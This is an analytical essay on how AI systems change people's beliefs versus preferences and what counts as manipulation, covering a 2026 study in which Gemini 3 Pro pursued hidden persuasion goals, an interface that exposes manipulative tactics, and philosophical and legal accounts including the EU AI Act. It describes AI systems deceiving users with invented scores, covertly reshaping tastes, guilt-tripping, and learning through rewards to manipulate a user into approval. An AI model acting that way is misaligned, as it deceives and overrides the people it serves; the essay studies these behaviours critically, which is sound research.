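Tsakas proposes a way to measure how likely the woman in the earlier example thinks her husband is to recover, which her choice of insurance doesn't show. He adds a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Her husband joins a drug trial, and she knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he was given. Her bets on the treatment can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovered, and how likely if he didn't.

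1. Use bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and if he doesn't. Say the answers are 80% and 40%.
2. Find the probability of recovery, r, that makes these answers consistent with the known 50%. Since 0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5, r is 25%.
3. Remove the effect of the drug. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%.

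She therefore thinks he would have a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. The earlier calculation, which assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her either way, gave 90%.

The method has four conditions. She must have no stake in the treatment once she knows the outcome. One result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the stated odds of getting the drug. And her two answers in the first step must differ, because otherwise any value of r would fit. Her choices can test the last condition if the first holds, but they can't confirm the first three. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an assumption with one that is easier to defend.

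A similar proxy for a taste for jazz would have to be something that might change the taste. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an assistant plays jazz in the background for a month, and the person isn't told the result. They start out 40% confident that they like jazz, and think a month of music has an even chance of converting someone who doesn't. They should then put the chance that the music was playing at 64% if they turn out to like jazz, and at 33% if they don't. Steps 2 and 3 then give 55% and 40%, so the method recovers the original belief. If the assistant's remark had first raised their belief to 70%, they would put those two chances at 55% and 33%, and the method would give 70%.

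A proxy can then, in principle, distinguish the two beliefs, which ordinary ticket choices could not, but the bets are hard to settle. If a bet pays only if the person likes jazz, someone has to check that they do, and only that person can say, with money at stake. They might also resent having had their taste changed in secret and enjoy the concert less, which would violate the first condition. The method is also an odd way to measure a belief about a taste, since it may change the taste.

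A less intrusive proxy would be a fact about the person that is correlated with liking jazz. Tsakas gives the example of a gene that half of all men carry and that is related to recovery. Suppose a music app has put half of its users in group A, and one user thinks there is a 40% chance that they like jazz. They estimate a 65% chance that they are in group A if they like jazz, and a 40% chance if they don't. These estimates are consistent with half of users being in group A, because 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5.

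This proxy can fail to detect the change researchers are looking for. After the assistant's remark, the person believes there is a 70% chance they like jazz. If their two answers stay the same, they should think there is a 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 57.5% chance they are in group A. A researcher who still uses the 50% from the app's records will calculate a belief of 40%, as before, and conclude that the remark had no effect. A coin toss avoids this problem because nothing the person learns about their taste beforehand affects the odds.

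Measuring the belief also tells us something about preferences. In the earlier table of rival explanations, a belief of 40% fitted the ticket purchase only if choosing the right evening mattered 3.5 times as much to someone who liked jazz as to someone who didn't. A belief of 70% fitted only if it mattered equally to both. Once the belief is known, only one of these explanations can be right. But the method can't show how much the person would enjoy the film in each state, because adding the same amount of enjoyment to every option in a state doesn't change their choices.

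### Estimating changes from records

Companies that run recommender systems record what they show people and what those people choose. Researchers can fit a model to these records in which a hidden preference changes in response to each recommendation. They can then simulate how that preference would change under a different recommender, or under an inaction baseline. This method doesn't require asking people questions or offering them bets, but it does require an assumption about what the hidden quantity is.

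Suppose a service promotes jazz to a large group of users, and the share who choose the concert rises from 35% to 77%. A model in which people know their tastes will estimate that their liking for the concert rose from 4.4 to 6.2. If each promotion in the model moves liking a fixed fraction of the way towards 8, that fraction must be one half. The model will then predict a liking of 7.1 after a second promotion, with 89% of users choosing the concert.

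Suppose instead that the promotion only changed what people believed, as the assistant's remark did. A second promotion, if people take it to be independent of the first, raises their belief from 70% to 89% and their expected liking to about 7.3. About 91% then choose the concert. The two models give the same prediction for the first promotion and differ by only two percentage points on the second, so predicting the next choice well is weak evidence for either model.

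The models' predictions differ much more once people have been to the concert. If the users' θ is 2 and they learn this in one evening, only about 5% will choose jazz the next time, whereas they would keep going if their preferences had really shifted. Records of what people do after trying something are therefore more useful than records of first clicks. Ratings are more useful still, if people base them on the experience and not on the title or poster.

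An observer could add belief to the model as a second hidden variable, but the records would then need to contain enough information to determine both variables. When Chen and colleagues added a person's own guess about how much they would enjoy a film to models of the MovieLens data, the average squared error of the predictions fell by 26%, even though the models already included other information about the person and the film. The person's earlier guesses about other films were not an adequate substitute. People know things about their likely enjoyment that don't appear in their past behaviour, and an observer whose model omits that information may mistake its effects for changes in taste.

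### What studies of AI influence record

Studies of persuasive AI could use any of these methods, but one large recent study measures beliefs and preferences on the same scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and gave their view again.

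The model had a hidden goal of moving people in a particular direction. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it no such techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The cards were one-sided too. The study therefore compares a persuasive conversation with persuasive reading, and has no group that received neither.

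Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change. People who started out neutral or on the model's side could strengthen their view, and people who started on the other side could cross the midpoint. The researchers also recorded whether people would act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

| Topic | Strengthened their view | Changed sides | Willingness to act |
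|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards for petitions, with no clear difference for donations |
| Investment | Both versions beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards for investing bonus money, with no clear difference for seeking advice |
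| Health supplement | The version not told to manipulate did worse than the cards | The version told to manipulate did best | No clear difference |

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when not, but it was about equally persuasive either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations within conversations, so the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

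The study defines belief change as "changes in internal belief or preference", and its three topics involve belief and preference in different proportions. In the investment task, participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one to make the most profit over five years. Since the goal was fixed, a change in their answer probably reflected a change in their beliefs about the funds. Someone who changes their mind about a policy may have learned what it would do or come to care about different consequences.

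The supplement question could involve a change in either beliefs or preferences. In the sleep version, one product works quickly but may leave people groggy in the morning, and the other is slower but less risky. Suppose someone thinks the fast one has a 40% chance of making them groggy, and that a groggy morning would reduce their enjoyment by 5 points. The risk then counts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 points against the fast product. If a conversation reduces this to 1 point, they may now think the chance is 20%, or they may mind a groggy morning only half as much. Their position on the scale would be the same in both cases.

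Researchers could separate the two by asking people how likely they think each side effect is and how much they would mind it if it happened. The answers would be easier to interpret than a single number, although people may not know how much they would mind, and the questions might make them think about side effects they would otherwise have ignored. Asking only about facts would also help show whether people had become better or worse informed. Akbulut and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information a model gave was one of the main sources of its persuasiveness. This suggests that much of the effect may come from changing people's beliefs about the world.

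Giving up bonus money to try a supplement is a more serious commitment than moving a slider, but it still depends on what the person expects from the product. The supplements didn't exist, so nobody could later report how well they slept, and the investment funds were also invented. For these topics, the study can't compare how much people expected to like a product with how much they actually liked it.

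The study could also have tested whether participants' views on the policies went back after a correction. At the end, every participant watched a video explaining the experiment, read further information and passed a comprehension quiz. Asking for their views again after that would have shown how much of the change remained. If it disappeared, it probably depended on trusting the model. If it lasted, participants might have come to care about different things, or they might have kept believing the model's claims, some of which were true.

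## Which kind of influence counts as manipulation

One simple answer is that an AI may legitimately change a person's beliefs, but that changing their preferences is manipulation. Some researchers have come close to defining manipulation this way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites work on recommender systems that equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference".

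Four versions of the jazz example test this answer. At the start of each, the person's θ is 2, but they think there is a 40% chance that it is 8. In all four, they end up buying a ticket.

- In the honest test, the app that is right 80% of the time truthfully reports a positive result, which happens to be one of its errors.
- In the invented score, the app tests nothing and reports the same positive result.
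- In the lessons, the person wishes they liked jazz and asks an AI tutor to help them. After a month, they love it.
- In the hidden music, a venue pays for an assistant to mix jazz into the sound of the person's videos, too quietly for them to notice. A month later they hear a jazz tune on the radio and find that they love it, but they don't know why.

| | θ at the concert | Belief in "8" | Verdict of the simple answer | Intuitive verdict |
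|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | 2 | 73% | legitimate | legitimate |
| Invented score | 2 | 73% | legitimate | manipulation |
| Lessons | 8 | 100% | manipulation | legitimate |
| Hidden music | 8 | 100% | manipulation | manipulation |

The simple answer is wrong about the invented score and the lessons. Someone could repair it by allowing only honest influence on beliefs, and by allowing changes of taste that the person asked for. But then honesty and consent would determine what counts as manipulation, and it would no longer matter whether the AI had changed a belief or a taste.

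The table also rules out more complicated answers based only on how much tastes and beliefs have changed. The honest test and the invented score leave the person with the same taste, the same belief and the same disappointing evening. The lessons and the hidden music both leave them with a new taste, an accurate belief and a good evening. Such answers therefore can't distinguish between the two cases in either pair.

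True but selective statements are harder to judge. Suppose an assistant reads fifty reviews by people whose tastes are similar to the user's and quotes only the five enthusiastic ones. Every quotation is accurate, but the selection misleads in the same way as the true claim "people like you love this" in the earlier example.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

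If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a hidden message to drink Coke would clearly bypass reason. The hidden music does something similar. But the invented score works only because the person does reason, correctly applying Bayes' rule to a report that is a lie. If manipulation must literally bypass reason, the lie isn't manipulation, and neither are guilt trips or flattery, which also leave people able to deliberate.

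A looser reading, which would cover any influence that works by something other than reasons, is too broad. Smokers may already know the dangers shown in graphic pictures, and a smart suit is weak evidence of how well someone will do a job, but few people would call either the pictures or the suit manipulative. The looser reading might also cover the lessons, since some of their effect probably comes from mere familiarity with the music.

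More recent proposals concern influence that damages a person's reasoning. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This fits the invented score, because the app would have reported a positive result whatever the person's taste. It also fits the selective reviews if the assistant would have found five enthusiastic ones for any concert. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The hidden music is harder to fit into Renzo's account, because by the time the person buys a ticket, they would enjoy the concert at 8 and the film at 5, so they have a good reason to go and are responding to it well. If anything went wrong, it happened during the month before, when they weren't deciding anything.

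Trickery accounts start from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each be faulty. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways. The invented score is plainly trickery, and so are the selective reviews if the assistant quotes them to mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the similar example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real crashes.

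It is less clear which ideal a new liking for jazz would violate. The person who heard the hidden music isn't wrong to enjoy the concert. They may wrongly suppose that their taste developed by itself, but that is a false belief about their past, not a fault in the taste. Trickery is therefore easier to identify in a belief shift than in a preference shift. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential and says it avoids counterexamples that damaged rival accounts, but argues that it still fails.

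People also call nagging, sulking and peer pressure manipulative, and neither trickery nor bypassing reason easily explains why. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to keep on good terms. An AI companion could do the same by acting hurt whenever the person chooses the film. If its sulking would lower the value of the film evening from 5 to 4, the person will go to the concert, which they still expect to rate 4.4. Their taste for jazz hasn't changed and neither has their belief about it, so the simple answer doesn't cover this case.

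Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure in his "Mistake Account" (2025), which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty mental state in cases of trickery and acting against one's own better judgment in cases of pressure. He acknowledges that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone. The case of the sulking companion is a reason to doubt it, because someone who prefers 4.4 to 4 is choosing as they judge best.

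Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and being hard to see through, which an influence can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. That feature is the lie in the case of the invented score and the secrecy in the case of the hidden music.

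### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation by secrecy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. They argue mainly from autonomy, since a person who doesn't know that something is influencing them can't consent to it, resist it or take it into account.

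This matches intuition in all four cases. The person knows about the honest test and the lessons, but doesn't know that the score is invented or that the music is playing. It also explains what is wrong with the selective reviews, since the person can't see the forty-five reviews the assistant left out. It applies equally to beliefs and tastes.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that such influence works partly through secrecy. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it. But the interface also explained how the hidden incentives could harm them,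 so the result doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. People may have resisted because they could see the tactics or because they had learned that the adviser was working against them.

Nagging and guilt trips are the usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are obvious. Radim Belohrad replies that manipulators still hide their intention. That fits false friends like Iago, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would classify an influence that someone is aware of as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if they don't. Yet coercion seems too strong a word for a sulking companion that leaves the person free to see the film. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold that people can be manipulated even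 when they know about the influence and understand how it works. For example, someone might stay up late watching a video app even though they know it picks each clip to keep them watching.

The definition can also cover too much, because people rarely know everything about an AI. A user may not know that a recommender is operating, how it chooses, or how its developers trained it. If not understanding the method were enough to make an influence manipulative, the honest test would count as manipulation for everyone who couldn't explain how the app turns their reactions into a score. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that any one standard for what a person must know would suit every context. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, partly because the question can prompt them to say yes.

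### Incentives, intent and harm

For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat covertness as one of four features on which a definition might draw. The others are:

- incentive, which exists if changing people would increase the reward the system receives in training
- intent, which a system has if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective
- harm, which on one proposal means that the person would have been better off, on balance, if the system had not acted

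They don't combine these into a definition, because each has problems.

An incentive to influence someone doesn't by itself make the influence manipulative. If the venue rewards an AI for every ticket sold, the AI has an incentive to run the honest test, since some of the people who take it will go to a concert they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a tutor rewarded when the student comes to love jazz has an incentive to change the student's taste. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either, because a system with random settings could, very improbably, behave as manipulatively as possible. Incentives matter mainly for prevention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so changing a system's rewards could stop it from learning to manipulate people.

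Requiring intent would exclude accidents, such as a recommender showing someone a misleading score once while trying out options at random. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a machine, and philosophers disagree about how much of it human manipulation needs. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to try to get one's way and be reckless about how. Michael Klenk requires even less. He thinks a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This definition fits AI systems well, because an algorithm that keeps whichever message sells the most tickets will do so whether the score in the message is honest or invented. The hidden music would count too, because whoever arranged it cared only that it worked. A good tutor would not count, because they try to show the student what there is to enjoy in jazz.

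Harm is a problematic criterion for manipulation because it depends on what the person's outcome is compared with, and by whose standards. The honest test and the invented score each leave the person 3 worse off, because each replaces a film worth 5 with a concert worth 2. The same invented score would leave someone with a θ of 8 better off by 3. If manipulation required harm, whether the app had manipulated someone would depend on a taste it had never measured. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can benefit its target and still be at least somewhat wrong, which is why people still debate "nudges" even when everyone agrees that a nudge makes people healthier.

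In the hidden music case, people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the harm. The concert is 3 better than the film by the person's new taste but 3 worse by their old one. Comparing the person with how they would have developed without the AI doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it only identifies what the AI changed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that for political views in particular, any line between harmful and harmless changes will be contested.

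Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whatever its effects. But that includes influence people can reasonably ask for. For example, a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is useful only because it changes what the student knows.

### What people want their preferences to be

If people can ask for an influence, whether it counts as manipulation might depend on their own wishes about how they change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use two ideas to distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a certain film. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change, such as being happy to learn from a teacher but not from subliminal messages.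 Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious methods of changing preferences interfere with autonomy, because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually won him over would be doing him a favour, while one that kept him away from mushrooms to protect his existing taste would leave him with a preference he doesn't want. For this reason, they criticise methods that penalise a recommender for every departure from how users' tastes would otherwise have developed. Causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone's preferences, but not whether the person welcomed the change.

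One suggestion is that a recommender could ask first, as film classifications warn viewers about what they are going to see. Before starting someone on a month of jazz, an assistant would tell them that it will probably change their taste and ask whether they mind. This requires the system to predict its own effects and people to know what they want to become. Those wishes can also conflict with what people want now. Someone may wish they liked jazz and still hate every lesson, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference (a preference about what to prefer) shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

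As it stands, this approach doesn't cover the invented score, because the score changes no preference. Ashton and Franklin note that discussions of preference manipulation often concern beliefs as well, but they leave separating the two for later. The approach is simple to extend to cases like the score, though, because people also have preferences about how others influence their beliefs, and few would agree in advance to let an app invent its results.

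The table applies each criterion to the four cases and to the selective reviews, assuming a person whose θ was 2 at the start.

| Manipulation is influence that… | Honest test | Invented score | Lessons | Hidden music | Selective reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses reasoning altogether | no | no | no | yes | no |
| tricks people into a faulty mental state | no | yes | no | unclear | yes |
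| puts pressure on people | no | no | no | no | no |
| people don't know about | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| is both covert and harmful | no | yes | no | depends on which taste counts | yes |
| people haven't agreed to, or wouldn't | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The criteria of secrecy and lack of agreement fit these cases best. Unlike secrecy, lack of agreement also covers the sulking companion. But it covers much else, including a friend who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop. That friend is a nuisance and perhaps disrespectful, but isn't obviously manipulative.

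### Two examples with the same numbers

In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can settle which influence is acceptable. They compare Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energize her. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

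Diana's scores for a nudge and for being left alone are the same as Bob's for conspiracy theories and for inaction, and the two examples have the same states, actions and transitions. Any formula that uses only these inputs therefore gives the same recommendation for both. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana off the couch. If they are right, every such formula is wrong about one of the two cases.

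Carroll and colleagues claim only that our intuitions about the two examples at least partly conflict, and they consider the nudge to Diana hard to assess because she may have every right to a quiet evening. Someone who thinks the AI should leave both people alone can reject the argument. That is harder to do with the lessons and the hidden music, where one person asked for the change and the other didn't know it was happening.

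One could object that the model leaves out the information that matters. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer, and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such gaps, but think that in practice nobody could record everything relevant. Using separate variables for tastes and beliefs fills one of the gaps. It distinguishes the two examples if Bob's new opinions consist of false beliefs about the world and Diana's new energy doesn't. It doesn't distinguish the lessons from the hidden music, because both produce the same tastes and the same beliefs about those tastes. For that, a model would also have to record what the person knew and what they had agreed to.

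### A test that every version of the person must pass

Carroll and colleagues propose one way to avoid deciding which of a person's preferences should count. They call an AI's policy unambiguously desirable if every condition the person could end up in would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In symbols, with EU_θ(π) for the total score that a person in condition θ would expect to give policy π,

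EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare would let an AI change someone only if the person before the change and the person after it both preferred the result to having no AI. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This is the only one of the eight objectives that never leaves any version of the person worse off than if the AI hadn't existed.

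Over three steps, the natural Bob gives a total of 30 to an AI that does nothing, and even one conspiracy theory would lower that total to −80, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Diana has the same scores, so the trainer must also do nothing.

The test permits little because it gives every version of a person a veto. It would probably block the lessons, even though the person asked to change, because a year of concerts rates 2 by their original taste and a year of films rates 5. This happens because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their reward functions score actions and states but can't directly score a move from one set of preferences to another, which leaves a person no way to express a wish to become a jazz lover.

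This criterion can even block the honest test if the AI uses scores learned from people's choices. Someone with a 40% belief scores the concert at 4.4 and the film at 5. After the test, the app would send them to the concert 44% of the time, so by their present scores the policy is worth 0.44 × 4.4 + 0.56 × 5 = 4.74, which is less than 5. But the test is worth having, because they would go to the concert only after good news. The calculation misses this because it scores the concert as if the person would learn nothing from the result. A model that keeps beliefs separate from tastes avoids the mistake.

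Carroll and colleagues say that if no action passes, the developers might ask whether they should build the system at all. That advice is sensible for Bob's recommender, but for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to help people change, it would often rule out the service people came for.

### Approval that the influence produced

Another possibility, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest, is that platforms could ask users afterwards whether they approve of a change. The person who heard the hidden music might well say they were glad.

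An influence can also produce the person's approval of it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she asked for help. Asking people about their meta-preferences doesn't avoid this problem because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, a recommender could change those first.

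Later approval of a change seems to count for something. Many adults, for example, are grateful for lessons they resisted as children. How much approval counts should depend on how likely people would have been to disapprove if the change had been bad. Suppose a new taste is equally likely to be good or bad for someone, and people later approve of 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the AI also makes people content with whatever they have become, so that they approve of 90% of bad changes as well, their approval leaves the chance at 50%.

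By this reasoning, approval is better evidence if the person knows how the change happened and was free to object. The assistant could tell the person about the hidden music and ask again. Someone who still says they are glad has given a more informed answer, though they already love jazz when they give it. If they would have agreed beforehand, the assistant could have asked them then.

The calculation assumes that whether the change was good for the person is a fact independent of their approval, which is true when the change is to their beliefs.

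### Whether preferences can be mistaken

A belief about one's taste can be true or false, and a person can find out which by spending an evening at the club. Changing the taste itself, from θ = 2 to θ = 8, neither corrects an error nor introduces one, because the old taste wasn't supposed to match anything. This may be why the simple answer is attractive. We can judge an influence on beliefs by whether it brings people closer to the truth, but we have no equally plain standard for an influence on tastes.

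However, how the app arrived at its report matters, as well as whether the report was right. Suppose the app gives an invented score to someone whose θ is 8. Their belief moves closer to the truth and they have a wonderful evening, but the app still lied to them about having tested their taste. Trickery theorists disagree about such cases, because some define a faulty belief by what the influencer thinks and others by what is actually true. A positive result from the honest test can also move someone further from the truth without any manipulation.

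Preferences can be criticized too. Some depend on false beliefs, as when someone who likes cigarettes thinks they are harmless. People also have preferences they wish they didn't, and Franklin and colleagues give the example of racist or sexist instincts. *Constructive Alignment* adds preferences that grew out of addiction or unequal power, and cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that what people want from work, care or obedience may reflect how others have treated them. It also notes that societies deliberately shape some values. Aristotle thought that moral education should train people's desires through habit, and schools still try to teach fairness and tolerance.

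Criticisms of a preference rely on different standards. If the preference depends on a false belief, the error is in the belief, and correcting it informs the person. If people reject one of their own preferences, they are judging it by their own standard, though they could end the conflict either by losing the preference or by ceasing to mind it. If a preference grew out of addiction or oppression, the criticism is about its history, as it is with the hidden music. A moral standard from outside the person is needed only to claim that a preference is wrong even though the person endorses it, is fully informed and had a decent upbringing. Many people would make that claim about a taste for cruelty, but nobody needs to make it about a taste for jazz.

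Outside standards can be used to judge changes in preferences, but fewer apply to any given taste than to a belief, and people disagree about them more. An AI developer who relies on such a standard to justify changing users' preferences has to defend it to people who don't share it. For ordinary tastes, it is easier to ask whether the person knew what was happening and wanted it.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

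European law approaches the question through people's decisions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that the Act prohibits. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, banned subliminal techniques that someone uses "in order to materially distort a person's behavior" in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 is broader. It covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if all of the following are true:

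1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers false beliefs through the words "deceptive" and "informed decision", but it doesn't mention preferences. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and as leaving people able to weigh accurate information and choose freely. The guidelines are therefore closer to the accounts that stress secrecy and autonomy than to any rule against changing what people like.

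The word "purposefully" again raises the question of a machine's intent. While the Act was still a proposal, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggested identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness. They treated covertness as a useful sign but not a requirement, because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intentions to an AI based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects people could have foreseen. Foreseeable effects would be the most useful basis when a system learned its methods on its own, since nobody may have intended those methods.

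Under the adopted text, the invented score is deceptive, impairs an informed decision and leads people to buy tickets they would not otherwise have bought. But one dull evening is hardly significant harm, so the ban probably would not cover the app. It would be much more likely to cover an invented score that led people to stop a medical treatment. Small harms might also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of platforms that keep people scrolling when they want to stop, where each session may leave little more than a load of laundry undone but the lost time can total years.

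Article 5 is harder to apply to the hidden music. The music may well be a subliminal technique, and it leads the person to buy a ticket. But when they buy it, they know that they love jazz and what an evening of it will be like, so it is hard to call their decision uninformed. To apply the ban, a court would have to hold that an informed decision also requires knowing where one's tastes came from. And if the music changes the person's taste but they never notice and keep going to the film, the ban doesn't apply because their decision hasn't changed.
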